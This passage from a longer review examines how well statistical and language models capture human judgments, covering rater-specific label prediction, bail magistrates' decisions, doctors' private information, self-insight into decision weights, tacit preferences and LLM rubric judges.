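A rater's past verdicts seem more useful than a demographic description. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item, individual raters' labels, or both. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another.

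The winning system, which Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, gives a language model the rater's demographics and as many of the rater's earlier labels as fit into the prompt, usually between 15 and 35. The model predicts the rater's next label, and the system combines these predictions into a distribution. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second with a similar approach. Sorensen and Choi also measured what happens when part of the information is missing:

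| Information in the prompt | Irony (error rate) | Sarcasm (error) | Same meaning (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and many earlier labels | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 |
| Many earlier labels only | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 |
| Demographics and one earlier label | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 |

The errors for sarcasm and meaning are fractions of the rating scale's length. Removing demographics made almost no difference, but keeping only one earlier label increased the error on every task in the table. The gain for irony was modest, since always predicting the most frequent label gives an error rate of 0.316.

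Another team did find that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model, so the result may depend on the system. The competition also tested only raters who had appeared in the training data, so it doesn't show whether demographics help with new raters, for whom they might be the only information available.

### The preceding conversation

A reply such as "you would say that" may seem harmless or hostile depending on what it answers. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) reports an experiment in which one group rated 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages without context and another group rated them with it. The verdict changed for 13 comments, or about 5 percent. Nine became toxic and four became non-toxic, so the share of toxic comments rose by only 2 percentage points. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) reports a larger effect in the opposite direction. In its study of 8,000 tweets, the share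 that raters called abusive fell from 18 to 10 percent when they saw the earlier messages.

If context changes only one verdict in twenty, adding it to a model cannot improve average accuracy by much, even if it decides those cases. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) note that comments whose perceived toxicity depends on context are rare in existing datasets, so models trained on those datasets tend to disregard context. They collected ratings of 10,000 comments with and without the preceding comment to study the problem.

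A model given the context may still use it differently from people. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used nearly all of those 10,000 comments to compare replies to toxic comments with replies to other comments. Raters who saw only the reply called it toxic 2.48 times as often when it answered a toxic comment. For raters who also saw the comment it answered, the ratio was 3.36. With all seven language models in the study, adding that comment instead weakened the link between toxic comments and toxic replies.

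### How to read a gain

If adding a variable improves the predictions, it carries information about the verdict that the model could not get from its other inputs, but the judge may not have used it. In Yue and Vance's main dataset of 1.25 million news comments, raters saw each comment alone, yet they called replies to toxic comments toxic 2.39 times as often as other replies. Toxic comments tend to attract toxic replies, so the earlier comment helps predict the verdict even though the raters never saw it. It would help less if the model already had the reply's text, but it might still help if the model missed insults that the raters noticed.

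Gains from information about raters need the same caution. Wang and colleagues had their models estimate the average view of all raters before predicting one person's verdict. Adding that person's demographics made the estimate of the average more accurate, even though the average doesn't depend on who the person is. So at least part of the benefit of demographics came from something other than knowing how groups differ. An identification number can show that a rater differs consistently from others, but not whether the rater is stricter, uses the scale differently or applies other criteria.

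If adding a variable brings no gain, the result is equally ambiguous, because the other inputs may already contain much of the same information. In a weighted sum, the gain in explained variance equals the squared correlation between the verdict and the part of the new variable that the old inputs don't predict. Suppose a marker grades essays entirely on vocabulary, and the model already has word length, which correlates with vocabulary at 0.99. Word length alone explains 98 percent of the variance in the marks, so adding vocabulary gains only 2 percentage points, even though vocabulary is the marker's only criterion. Similarly, the layers for demographic groups in the 2023 experiment may have added nothing because each rater's own layer could already reflect the influence of age or education.

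A poor measurement of the variable can also hide its importance. When Hashemi and colleagues removed the question about redundancy from LLM-Rubric, the correlation on real users fell only from 0.350 to 0.348. GPT-3.5's answers to that question had a correlation of just 0.03 with the annotators' own ratings of redundancy, so the network never had a usable measure of it, and the annotators may still have minded repetition. Removing the question about whether citations were present, which GPT-3.5 answered much more accurately, reduced the correlation to 0.075. That is lower than the 0.211 the network reached without any of the eight narrower questions, so even this large drop is an unreliable guide to how much citations mattered to the annotators.

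## Court and hospital decisions in which the judge saw more than the model

Researchers can add a missing variable to a model only if somebody recorded it, and in courts and hospitals much of what a judge responds to never reaches a database. A magistrate watches the defendant and hears lawyers argue, and a doctor examines and questions the patient. The model gets only data such as age, past charges or test results. In a laboratory study that met Hoffman's conditions, any part of the judgments that a weighted sum failed to predict had to come from random error or an unusual way of combining the cues. In real decisions, it can also come from facts that only the judge had.

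*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, divides the influences on a court decision into recorded facts, relevant facts missing from the data (such as a defendant's remorse) and noise (such as the judge's tiredness). Neither remorse nor tiredness is in the data, so an analyst cannot easily tell their effects apart.

Real records also usually contain only one person's decision on each case, so nobody can check directly whether colleagues would have agreed. Nor do cases necessarily reach people at random. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a child-abuse hotline in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They note that staff on night or weekend shifts may get very different calls than staff on other shifts. Someone who fits a model to one worker's decisions could then mistake the effects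 of the shift for the worker's own criteria.

### Small decision trees for 21 magistrates

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues modelled magistrates' decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Under a 2019 legal settlement, the county releases most people accused of misdemeanours (less serious crimes) without a hearing. Others, such as those accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while awaiting trial, go before a magistrate. The magistrate can grant a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or demand a secured bond, in which case the defendant can still go free by paying.

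The researchers used 22,361 decisions from 2020 to 2025. They left out cases in which a magistrate had approved release on paper without a hearing, which removed many easy grants. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of the remaining cases. The data covered the charges, the defendant's criminal record, and personal details such as age, sex and race.

The researchers fitted small decision trees for each magistrate. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25, and each path through the questions ends in a predicted verdict. No path had more than five questions. The program scored trees on their errors and size, and gave grants and refusals equal total weight although refusals were far more common.

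For each magistrate, the program listed every tree that scored within 1 percent of the best one. This list, called the magistrate's Rashomon set, contained between 7 and 1,188 trees, depending on the magistrate. Trees in the same set could use different cues. For one magistrate, one tree used age, while another instead used whether the defendant had a medical condition. A researcher who had fitted only one tree might have reported either cue as the magistrate's criterion.

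### The cases that every good tree got wrong

Some decisions contradicted every tree in the magistrate's Rashomon set. They made up between 2 and 33 percent of each magistrate's cases and about 18 percent of all cases, or roughly 4,000. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 of them and found an explanation of one of three kinds for every one:

- **Errors in the data.** On one form, the magistrate had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond. The database listed a personal bond, but the magistrate's comments argued against it.
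- **Events outside the county.** One defendant had missed a court date and said he had been in custody elsewhere at the time. The magistrate took this into account and granted a personal bond.
- **Details with no place in the database.** Two men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and he got a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and he did not.

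The paper gives no count for each kind. It calls all of these cases noise, but only the data errors fit that description. In the other cases the magistrate was responding to a real fact, which makes them examples of hidden context.

Finding an explanation for all 100 cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because hearing notes contain many details and someone looking for a reason will usually find one. The researchers don't report reading a comparison sample of cases that the trees predicted correctly. Notes on those cases probably also mention injuries and charges elsewhere, so the presence of such a detail doesn't prove that it changed the verdict. The 18 percent figure also doesn't measure how often unrecorded facts mattered, because a model can predict a verdict correctly even if the judge acted on a fact the model didn't have, as the example of the two doctors with identical records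 showed.

Reading the forms helped the researchers interpret the trees. Several magistrates seemed to favour personal bonds for defendants whom the immigration authorities wanted to detain. The forms suggested that these magistrates expected the authorities to deal with the defendants anyway, though from the trees alone the pattern could look like leniency towards immigrants.

### Do the magistrates "behave algorithmically"?

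Manchanda and colleagues conclude that the magistrates "generally behave algorithmically", meaning that simple formulas capture their decisions. To test this, they removed the unexplained cases and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 percent of those decisions.

Guessing "refused" every time would have been right in 82.5 percent of the original cases. Before the removal, the accuracy of the best trees ranged from 61 to 99 percent, with a median of 78 percent, and only eight of the 21 exceeded 82.5 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because refusal rates differ between magistrates, and because a tree that gives grants and refusals equal weight identifies more of the grants but makes extra errors on refusals.

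A fairer measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of refusals predicted correctly + share of grants predicted correctly)

Always guessing "refused" scores 50 percent on this measure. On the remaining cases, the new trees for four magistrates the paper discusses in detail scored 75, 82, 93 and 93 percent. So the trees contain information about how these magistrates decide.

Removing the unexplained cases is a more serious problem, because it raises the score without improving the predictions. Suppose a tree is right about 78 cases out of 100. If the researchers discard 18 of the 22 cases it got wrong, the same tree is right about 78 of 82, or 95 percent. In a more extreme example, a magistrate grants personal bonds by lottery in 17.5 percent of cases. The rule "always refuse" is wrong only about the grants, so discarding its errors would give it a perfect score. Weighting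 grants and refusals equally guards against this extreme case but not the inflation in general.

We can roughly correct for the inflation by counting the discarded cases as errors. For a magistrate with the average share of unexplained cases (18 percent), a tree that matches 85 percent of the remaining decisions matches about 0.85 × 0.82 = 70 percent of all decisions. Balanced accuracy shrinks by a similar proportion, since the removal hardly changed the ratio of grants to refusals. A score of 93 percent would become about 76 percent, still well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even these corrected figures may be too high, because the researchers seem to have scored the trees on the same cases they used to fit them.

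Removing the cases that the trees get wrong also exaggerates the importance of the cues they use. In an invented example, a magistrate refuses 70 of 100 young defendants and 30 of 100 older ones. A tree that predicts refusal for the young and a grant for the old is wrong in 60 of the 200 cases. With those 60 removed, age seems to decide every case.

After removing some of the cases, Manchanda and colleagues ranked the cues using models they had deliberately overfitted. Age was among the most important cues for all 21 magistrates, the number of earlier warrants for 19, and whether the defendant was African American for 12. An auditor would need to know whether the result for race holds with all the cases included, and whether race was a proxy for something unrecorded. The evidence supports the conclusion that a few recorded facts predict a good part of these magistrates' decisions, which is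 more modest than the paper's conclusion.

### Similar cases before different magistrates

Manchanda and colleagues also compared the magistrates' decisions directly. They took a case and found two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by another. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. Cases counted as similar if their recorded facts were close, with extra weight on facts such as the offence and the defendant's age. Similar cases got the same verdict 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate decided both, and about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did.

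The paper describes 55 percent as close to random guessing, but chance agreement is not 50 percent when one verdict is much more common. If two magistrates each refused 82.5 percent of cases at random, they would agree in

0.825² + 0.175² = 0.71

or 71 percent of cases. By this standard, a magistrate's agreement of 76 percent with his or her own decisions is only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.17. Agreement of 55 percent between magistrates is actually below chance. Large differences in the magistrates' refusal rates could produce such a low figure, as could a sample with too many grants. The paper doesn't explain it.

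Unrecorded details that vary at random from case to case would lower both magistrates' agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other, so they cannot explain why the first is higher. Differences in the cases magistrates receive could explain part of the gap. The researchers trained a program to guess the magistrate from the recorded facts of a case, and its balanced accuracy was 12.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for random guessing. If the recorded facts differ between magistrates, the unrecorded ones may differ too.

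### A model of New York's bail judges

Manchanda and colleagues had no data on what happened to defendants afterwards, so their study cannot show whether the magistrates were right to depart from the trees. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had examined that question for New York City bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model to predict outcomes, mainly whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court. They estimated that following the model could have reduced such misconduct by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing misconduct.

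They trained another model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the outcomes. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, this model was also better than the judges at reducing misconduct. Goldberg had found that models of clinicians did better than the clinicians, but those clinicians had only the information given to the models, whereas the New York judges had met the defendants.

Comparisons like these are missing some outcomes, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random and that some judges were more lenient than others. Lenient judges released many defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed, and the outcomes for those defendants are known. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

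Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the judges' inconsistency hurt their decisions more than their private information helped. On this account, the unrecorded factors that influenced the judges, such as their own mood or the defendant's appearance (which researchers later studied using mug shots), were mostly noise. The judges also systematically gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. A model of the judges would presumably copy this mistake, so its advantage must come from elsewhere.

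### Noise or private information

The rival explanation is that judges depart from the model because they have learned something useful. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* does not rule this out, since its conclusion is about the net effect. *Open the Jail Cell Doors, HAL* (2018) quotes a New York judge responding to a defence lawyer who had urged him or her to consider only the nine factors listed in the law. The judge said that sometimes you stare at a defendant and sense that the person is "just going to take a hike". That feeling might reflect a real sign of flight risk or prejudice, and court data would not record either.

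A judge can have useful private information and still do worse than a model without it. Suppose a defendant's true risk is A + U, where A summarises the recorded facts and has a variance of 1, and U is what the judge learns at the hearing and has a variance of 0.25. The judge's estimate is A + U + e, where e is the effect of mood and has a variance of 1. If A, U and e are independent, a model of the judge recovers A.

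| Prediction | Formula | Correlation with the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | A + U + e | 0.75 |
| The model of the judge | A | 0.89 |
| The model, adjusted slightly towards the judge | A + 0.2 × (U + e) | 0.92 |

The model predicts better than the judge because the judge's mood adds more error than the hearing removes. But the best prediction uses both the model and the judge, so replacing the judge with the model would lose what the judge learned at the hearing.

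Whether overrides reflect more noise or more useful information may depend on the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where bail judges can override an algorithm's recommendation. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have and 10 percent did better.

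Angelova and colleagues then fitted a model to the judges' release decisions, using only information that the algorithm also had. The more skilled judges clearly outperformed this model, which suggests that they were using relevant private information. The less skilled judges, like the judges in New York, did worse than the model. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release.

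Both groups used the recorded information in much the same way, so comparing models fitted to their decisions would probably not reveal which judges were skilled, and the researchers could tell only because they had data on outcomes. The evidence about the skilled judges is limited. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the sample at 62 judges, so the top 10 percent is only about six people. Angelova and colleagues allowed for sampling error when they estimated the size of this group, but some of its members may still have been lucky, and the same luck would help them outperform the model.

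A departure from the model can also look like noise because the researchers chose too narrow an outcome. Staff at the child-abuse hotline decide which calls deserve an investigation, with help from models that predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff treated some calls as high-risk when models of removal did not. An investigation can help a family even if the child is not removed, so the staff may have been right about these calls. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts can also agree with each other because they share a bias.

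Even with good data on outcomes, researchers still need assumptions about what judges want. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data and estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. He had to assume that some facts about a defendant affect a judge's estimate of the risk but not how much risk the judge will accept. Without such an assumption, he could not have distinguished mistaken predictions from unusual preferences, which was also the problem with the two magistrates who detained the same defendants.

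### Swapping the doctors' decisions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for useful private information that doesn't require a model of the expert. It relies on the fact that any rule based only on the recorded facts has to treat identical cases alike, apart from random error. If an expert treats them differently and is usually right, the expert must know something else. The test has four steps:

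1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it comes up heads, give each case the expert's forecast for the other.
3. Count the errors in the forecasts after these swaps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find how often the swapped forecasts do at least as well as the real ones.

If the expert has no useful private information, the swaps should increase errors about as often as they reduce them. If the real forecasts contain fewer errors than nearly all the swapped versions, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

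Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a forecast of a bad outcome, which they defined as needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or being sent home and returning to hospital within 30 days. The recorded facts were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that includes blood pressure, pulse and blood-test results. Simple cut-offs on this score made more correct decisions than the doctors did:

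| Who gets admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of bad outcomes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors' choices | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Patients scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Patients scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors nevertheless passed the test. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions made no difference, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the right patient 42 times and the wrong one twice. Coin tosses would produce a result at least this good less than once in ten billion attempts.

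The doctors did worse than the score by simple accuracy but still had useful information the score lacked. The test cannot show what that information was. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score. The information could also be something in the patient's file that the score doesn't use. "Private" here means only that the information was not among the score's nine inputs.

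The test also cannot reliably detect influences on a judge that are unrelated to the outcome. If doctors admitted well-dressed patients more readily, and dress had nothing to do with the outcome, swapping their decisions would not reliably increase the errors, so a doctor could rely heavily on an unrecorded criterion and still fail the test. A pass for a group of doctors also doesn't show that each of them has useful information.

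The result could be misleading if the doctors' decisions affected the outcomes. A patient in hospital can get urgent treatment for bleeding, and that treatment counts as a bad outcome. A similar patient at home might recover without treatment and count as a good outcome, which would make the doctors' forecasts look better than they were. The problem is probably smaller than it could have been, because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment at these hospitals and the data showed whether discharged patients came back. It is much worse in bail decisions, because a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date.

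Exact matches are rare when the data are as detailed as an image. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that a chosen set of models cannot tell apart, meaning that within each group every model's predictions are at most weakly related to the outcome. They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models that predict whether part of a lung has collapsed. All eight models predicted a collapse for 148 of the patients. Three radiologists cleared 43, 48 and 19 percent of the patients in this group who had no collapse, but also 16, 27 and 7 percent of those who had one.

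The radiologists had only the X-rays, so they cannot have learned anything from meeting the patients. They must have read the images in a way that the models did not. The answers counted as correct came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so part of the first group's advantage may be a habit of reading X-rays that both groups share. In the unexplained Harris County cases, some magistrates may likewise have used only recorded facts but combined them in a way that a tree with five questions cannot represent.

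## Comparing fitted models with the criteria people state

A doctor or magistrate asked about their criteria can mention facts missing from a database and explain how those facts affected the decision. But people may not know what influenced them, or may name the criteria they think they should use. Researchers therefore compare judges' stated criteria with models fitted to their verdicts. Psychologists call a close match self-insight.

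### Stated weights and fitted weights

In a typical study, a judge completes a policy-capturing task, then divides 100 points among the cues to show how much each one counted. The researcher compares these stated weights with the fitted ones. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that the two often differ. Judges tended to report using many cues, but a few cues carried most of the weight in the fitted models.

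People may know their own policy but be bad at putting numbers on it. To test this, Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, asked people to pick out their own fitted weights from among other people's, and found that they could. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test in which 32 British family doctors tried to find their own prescribing policy in sets that included other doctors' policies. They were no better at identifying the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had fitted. If regression had badly distorted what the doctors knew about themselves, their own statements should have been easier to recognise.

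In a larger and more recent test, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found a good deal of self-insight. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine attributes such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Afterwards they reported the weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. The researchers then fitted seven models to each person's choices, a weighted sum and six built from the shortcuts.

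The correlation between stated and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so naming that attribute was enough for a perfect correlation. Without people who used a single attribute, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

A weighted sum best described only 40 percent of the participants. Morris and colleagues point out that the studies of the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone used one, and so probably misjudged self-insight. People knew less about their method than about their weights, though. Those who had used a shortcut were only about twice as likely to report using one as those who hadn't.

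People could report their weights accurately without observing their own reasoning, by remembering what they chose and working out the weights from that. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them for guessing the participant's weights and method accurately. The participants' own reports were more accurate than the observers' guesses. A judge's own account can therefore contain information that an attentive reader of the verdicts would miss. But these participants had just made 100 choices using a short list of attributes, which is much easier to report on than years of medical practice.

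### Why a mismatch does not show which side is wrong

*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes these comparisons as two separate attempts to recover a judge's policy, one by statistics and one by asking the judge. If the results differ, either attempt may have failed.

A person's stated weights can differ from the fitted ones even when both are correct. Suppose someone scores homes as 2 × location + 1 × size. In the homes studied, location and size are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 1. Location then contributes (2 × 0.25)² = 0.25 to the variance of the scores and size contributes 1, so their relative weights, as Hoffman defined them, are 0.2 and 0.8. The person correctly reports that the rule weights location twice as heavily as size. The researcher also correctly finds that size contributes four times as much to the variance, because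 these homes differ much less in location than in size.

The fitted model can also be wrong about the person's criteria because it has the wrong form, the data omit a cue, or the cues are too strongly correlated to separate their weights. The stated criteria may be wrong because the person was asked for weights but thinks in exceptions and cut-offs, or because they described an ideal policy instead of the one they used.

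Asking judges to think aloud while they decide avoids some of these problems, because they don't have to remember or summarise anything. In 1979, Hillel Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz compared this method with regression and argued that the two can describe the same judgement at different levels of detail. A doctor might say, "The blood pressure is very low, so this is urgent," and go on to check the pulse only when the blood pressure is normal. A regression on the same doctor's ratings would estimate how much each measurement matters on average, and would give weight to both because either can make a case urgent. It would not show the order of the checks, which is visible in the transcript.

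People who think aloud don't voice everything they notice. Someone also has to turn their words into a rule, and if they do this badly, a correct account can look wrong. This may have happened with Hoffman's psychologist who rated sociability.

### What people said about allocating kidneys

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney. Kitch and Shah cited these interviews as evidence of non-linear rules. Participants first discussed which facts about patients should count, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their choices. The patient descriptions listed the years of life a transplant would add, dependents, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

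Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because they didn't want to weigh one child's loss of a parent against two children's. The interviewers had mentioned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several participants considered waiting time only once it reached that range. Others ignored a difference of two years on the list as too small to matter. Two participants counted child dependents only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that the children probably were too.

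A weighted sum cannot represent any of these rules exactly. Yet when Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of ways to decide, many said that assigning weights to the features was closest to what they did. They could say which features mattered more but could not give precise weights. Many also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. The reasons they gave while deciding were more informative than these later descriptions.

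The interviews don't establish that the stated rules produced the choices. Three choices per person are far too few to fit a model, and a participant could have chosen a patient first and then found a threshold to justify it. The researchers had also picked two of the three pairs because people in an earlier study often changed their answers to them, so easier cases might have needed fewer special rules. The interviews do provide forms that a model builder could test on a larger set of verdicts, such as a yes-or-no variable for dependents.

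### How much of a preference written criteria can capture

A list of criteria may still leave something out, even if many people help to write it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much. They collected 2.8 million texts with verdicts that people had already given, such as a conference's decision to accept a paper, an editor's choice of a story for the homepage, or readers' votes for a joke. From these they built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, and compared three kinds of model:

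1. **Programs.** The model uses only features that a computer program can check, such as whether a change to some software makes a failing test pass.
2. **Programs and written criteria.** A language model also reads each text and scores it on criteria stated in words, such as whether every step in a proof is justified. A second model learns to combine the scores.
3. **Full text.** A language model learns from the texts and the verdicts directly, with or without the criterion scores, whichever predicts better.

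The models are nested, meaning each has access to everything the previous one uses. Most of the criteria came from automatic search methods, including AutoMetrics, which propose criteria after comparing texts people preferred with texts they didn't. The researchers also drew on more than 53,000 criteria that people wrote in rubrics, professional guides and community rules.

They scored each model by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other text. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture is

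share = (AUC with written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC with full text − 0.5)

In predicting votes on Reddit short stories, programs reached an AUC of 0.609, adding written criteria raised it to 0.665, and using the full text gave 0.792. Since chance is 0.5, the programs and written criteria together achieved 57 percent of the full text's improvement over chance (0.165 / 0.292).

The table applies this formula to the 28 tasks with usable scores for both models. One share was above 100 percent because the written criteria predicted better than the full text, and the table counts it as 100.

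| Field | Tasks | Median share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 92% | 72–99% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68–95% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68–96% |
| Creative writing | 5 | 66% | 27–100% |
| Academic papers | 3 | 61% | 58–64% |

The paper's introduction seems inconsistent about humour. It groups humour with creative writing and peer review as fields in which criteria capture "only" 61 to 85 percent, then describes humour as highly articulable. The medians in the table explain this, since academic papers are at the bottom of that range and humour is at the top, just below law.

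Humour's position is uncertain. The 96 percent comes from predicting which jokes moderators removed, and in one of the paper's robustness checks the written criteria have an AUC of 0.70 on that task instead of 0.90. With the lower value, the share would be about 48 percent and humour's median would fall to 81 percent. One of the best criteria for predicting votes on jokes was "virality/shareability". Using it is close to asking the language model to guess the votes, so it may predict well without being anyone's reason for laughing.

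The lowest share in the table, 27 percent, also needs careful interpretation because the researchers fitted one model to moderators' removals of posts in four online communities with different rules. In a model for the books community alone, the written criteria had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.61 for all four together.

### Allowing for criteria that nobody has found

The search for criteria might have stopped too soon. To allow for this, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If the latest catch contains many species that nobody had caught before, plenty probably remain. For criteria, the estimate is

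most that missing criteria could add = G × μ / (1 − μ)

Here G is the gain in AUC from the search so far, and μ is the share of proposals in the last round that no earlier round had produced. For the short stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367. Missing criteria could therefore add about 0.009, which would raise the AUC from 0.665 to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

The search has covered about 63 percent of the criteria it tends to propose, and these added 0.015. If the other 37 percent are no more valuable in proportion, they can add at most 0.009. This assumes that the search finds the most useful criteria first. The estimate does not account for valuable criteria that the search methods hardly ever propose.

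Spangher and colleagues tested the formula by cutting searches short and checking whether later gains stayed within its predicted limit. In a footnote they write that it held at all 30 stopping points, but their appendix shows at least nine failures, mostly early in a search. For the short stories, the limit after two rounds was 0.002, but later rounds added 0.011. The formula did better late in a search, which is when the researchers rely on it. They calculated a limit for ten tasks. On four, including the BBC's most-read stories and the papers that conferences highlighted, the written criteria's score plus the limit equals or exceeds the full-text model's score, so there may be no lasting gap.

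The measured gap could also be too large because the full-text model uses features unrelated to quality, such as the standard opening line of a press release or signs that a joke has been copied many times. Spangher and colleagues removed many such features from the data and, on 13 tasks, also subtracted from the model's score whatever the remaining ones could predict. The full-text model then beat the written criteria on only three of those tasks. They consider this test too strict, because a feature like length can go along with real quality, and the subtraction removes both. The shares in the table use the scores before this subtraction, so the real gaps may be smaller.

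### Whether the rest is tacit knowledge

The gap between fitted models and stated criteria seems to reflect tacit knowledge, which is what people know but cannot put into words. Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge, because they have ruled out only some other explanations. The gap tends to be larger when more people take part in a verdict (correlation 0.46), which fits the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that groups hold some knowledge collectively.

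Several explanations remain. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, so a good editor might be able to state criteria that the search missed. The result also depends on which language model reads the criteria. On votes for jokes, one set of criteria had an AUC of 0.75 with a large Google model and 0.68 with a small Meta model. The verdicts are also imperfect measures of preference, since people may cite a paper because it is famous. For most tasks, the researchers lacked individual ratings, so they could not separate a group's shared but unstated preferences from differences among its members.

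Two annotators read 50 texts per task that scored high with the full-text model but low on the written criteria, and described what the texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but found it harder to define these qualities in more detail. A language model might need that detail to score them reliably. Part of the gap may therefore come from criteria that people can name but cannot yet explain well enough for a machine.

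### Conventions that a rubric leaves out

Human raters may also share habits that the rubric doesn't mention. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave five automated judges the same written criteria and compared their verdicts with human ratings from seven public datasets. Three were LLM judges. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, a newer type that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation.

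Seven of the nine item sets used ordered levels, such as 1 to 5, and on all seven the automated judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The table shows the average QWK for Jev and the three LLM judges. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

| Items | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | Rater with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
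| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns in a dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Replies by AI assistants | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chat replies on a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chat replies in a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Random error in the human labels could produce much of this pattern, because it lowers agreement with the labels but not agreement between machines. On four of the six sets with several raters, the judges agreed with the labels better than a rater agreed with the other raters. The essays are the clear exception. Human raters put 36 percent of their ratings at the top two levels, while Jev and the LLM judges each put at most about 4 percent there.

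Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. For example, the top level for grammar described the writing as native-like. Raters used to learners' essays might have given that level to a very good learner, while a judge with only the text took the description literally.

The Decider's result is a problem for this explanation. It had the same texts, yet matched the human label for 51.0 percent of the essay ratings, close to a human rater's 51.4 percent. It might have picked up similar conventions in training, but Rao and Callison-Burch leave the result unexplained. They call their account exploratory because they inferred the possible conventions from the judges' errors. They propose testing it by rewriting the grammar scale and adding sample essays for each level. Shared training data or a general tendency to avoid top marks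 could also explain the low scores.

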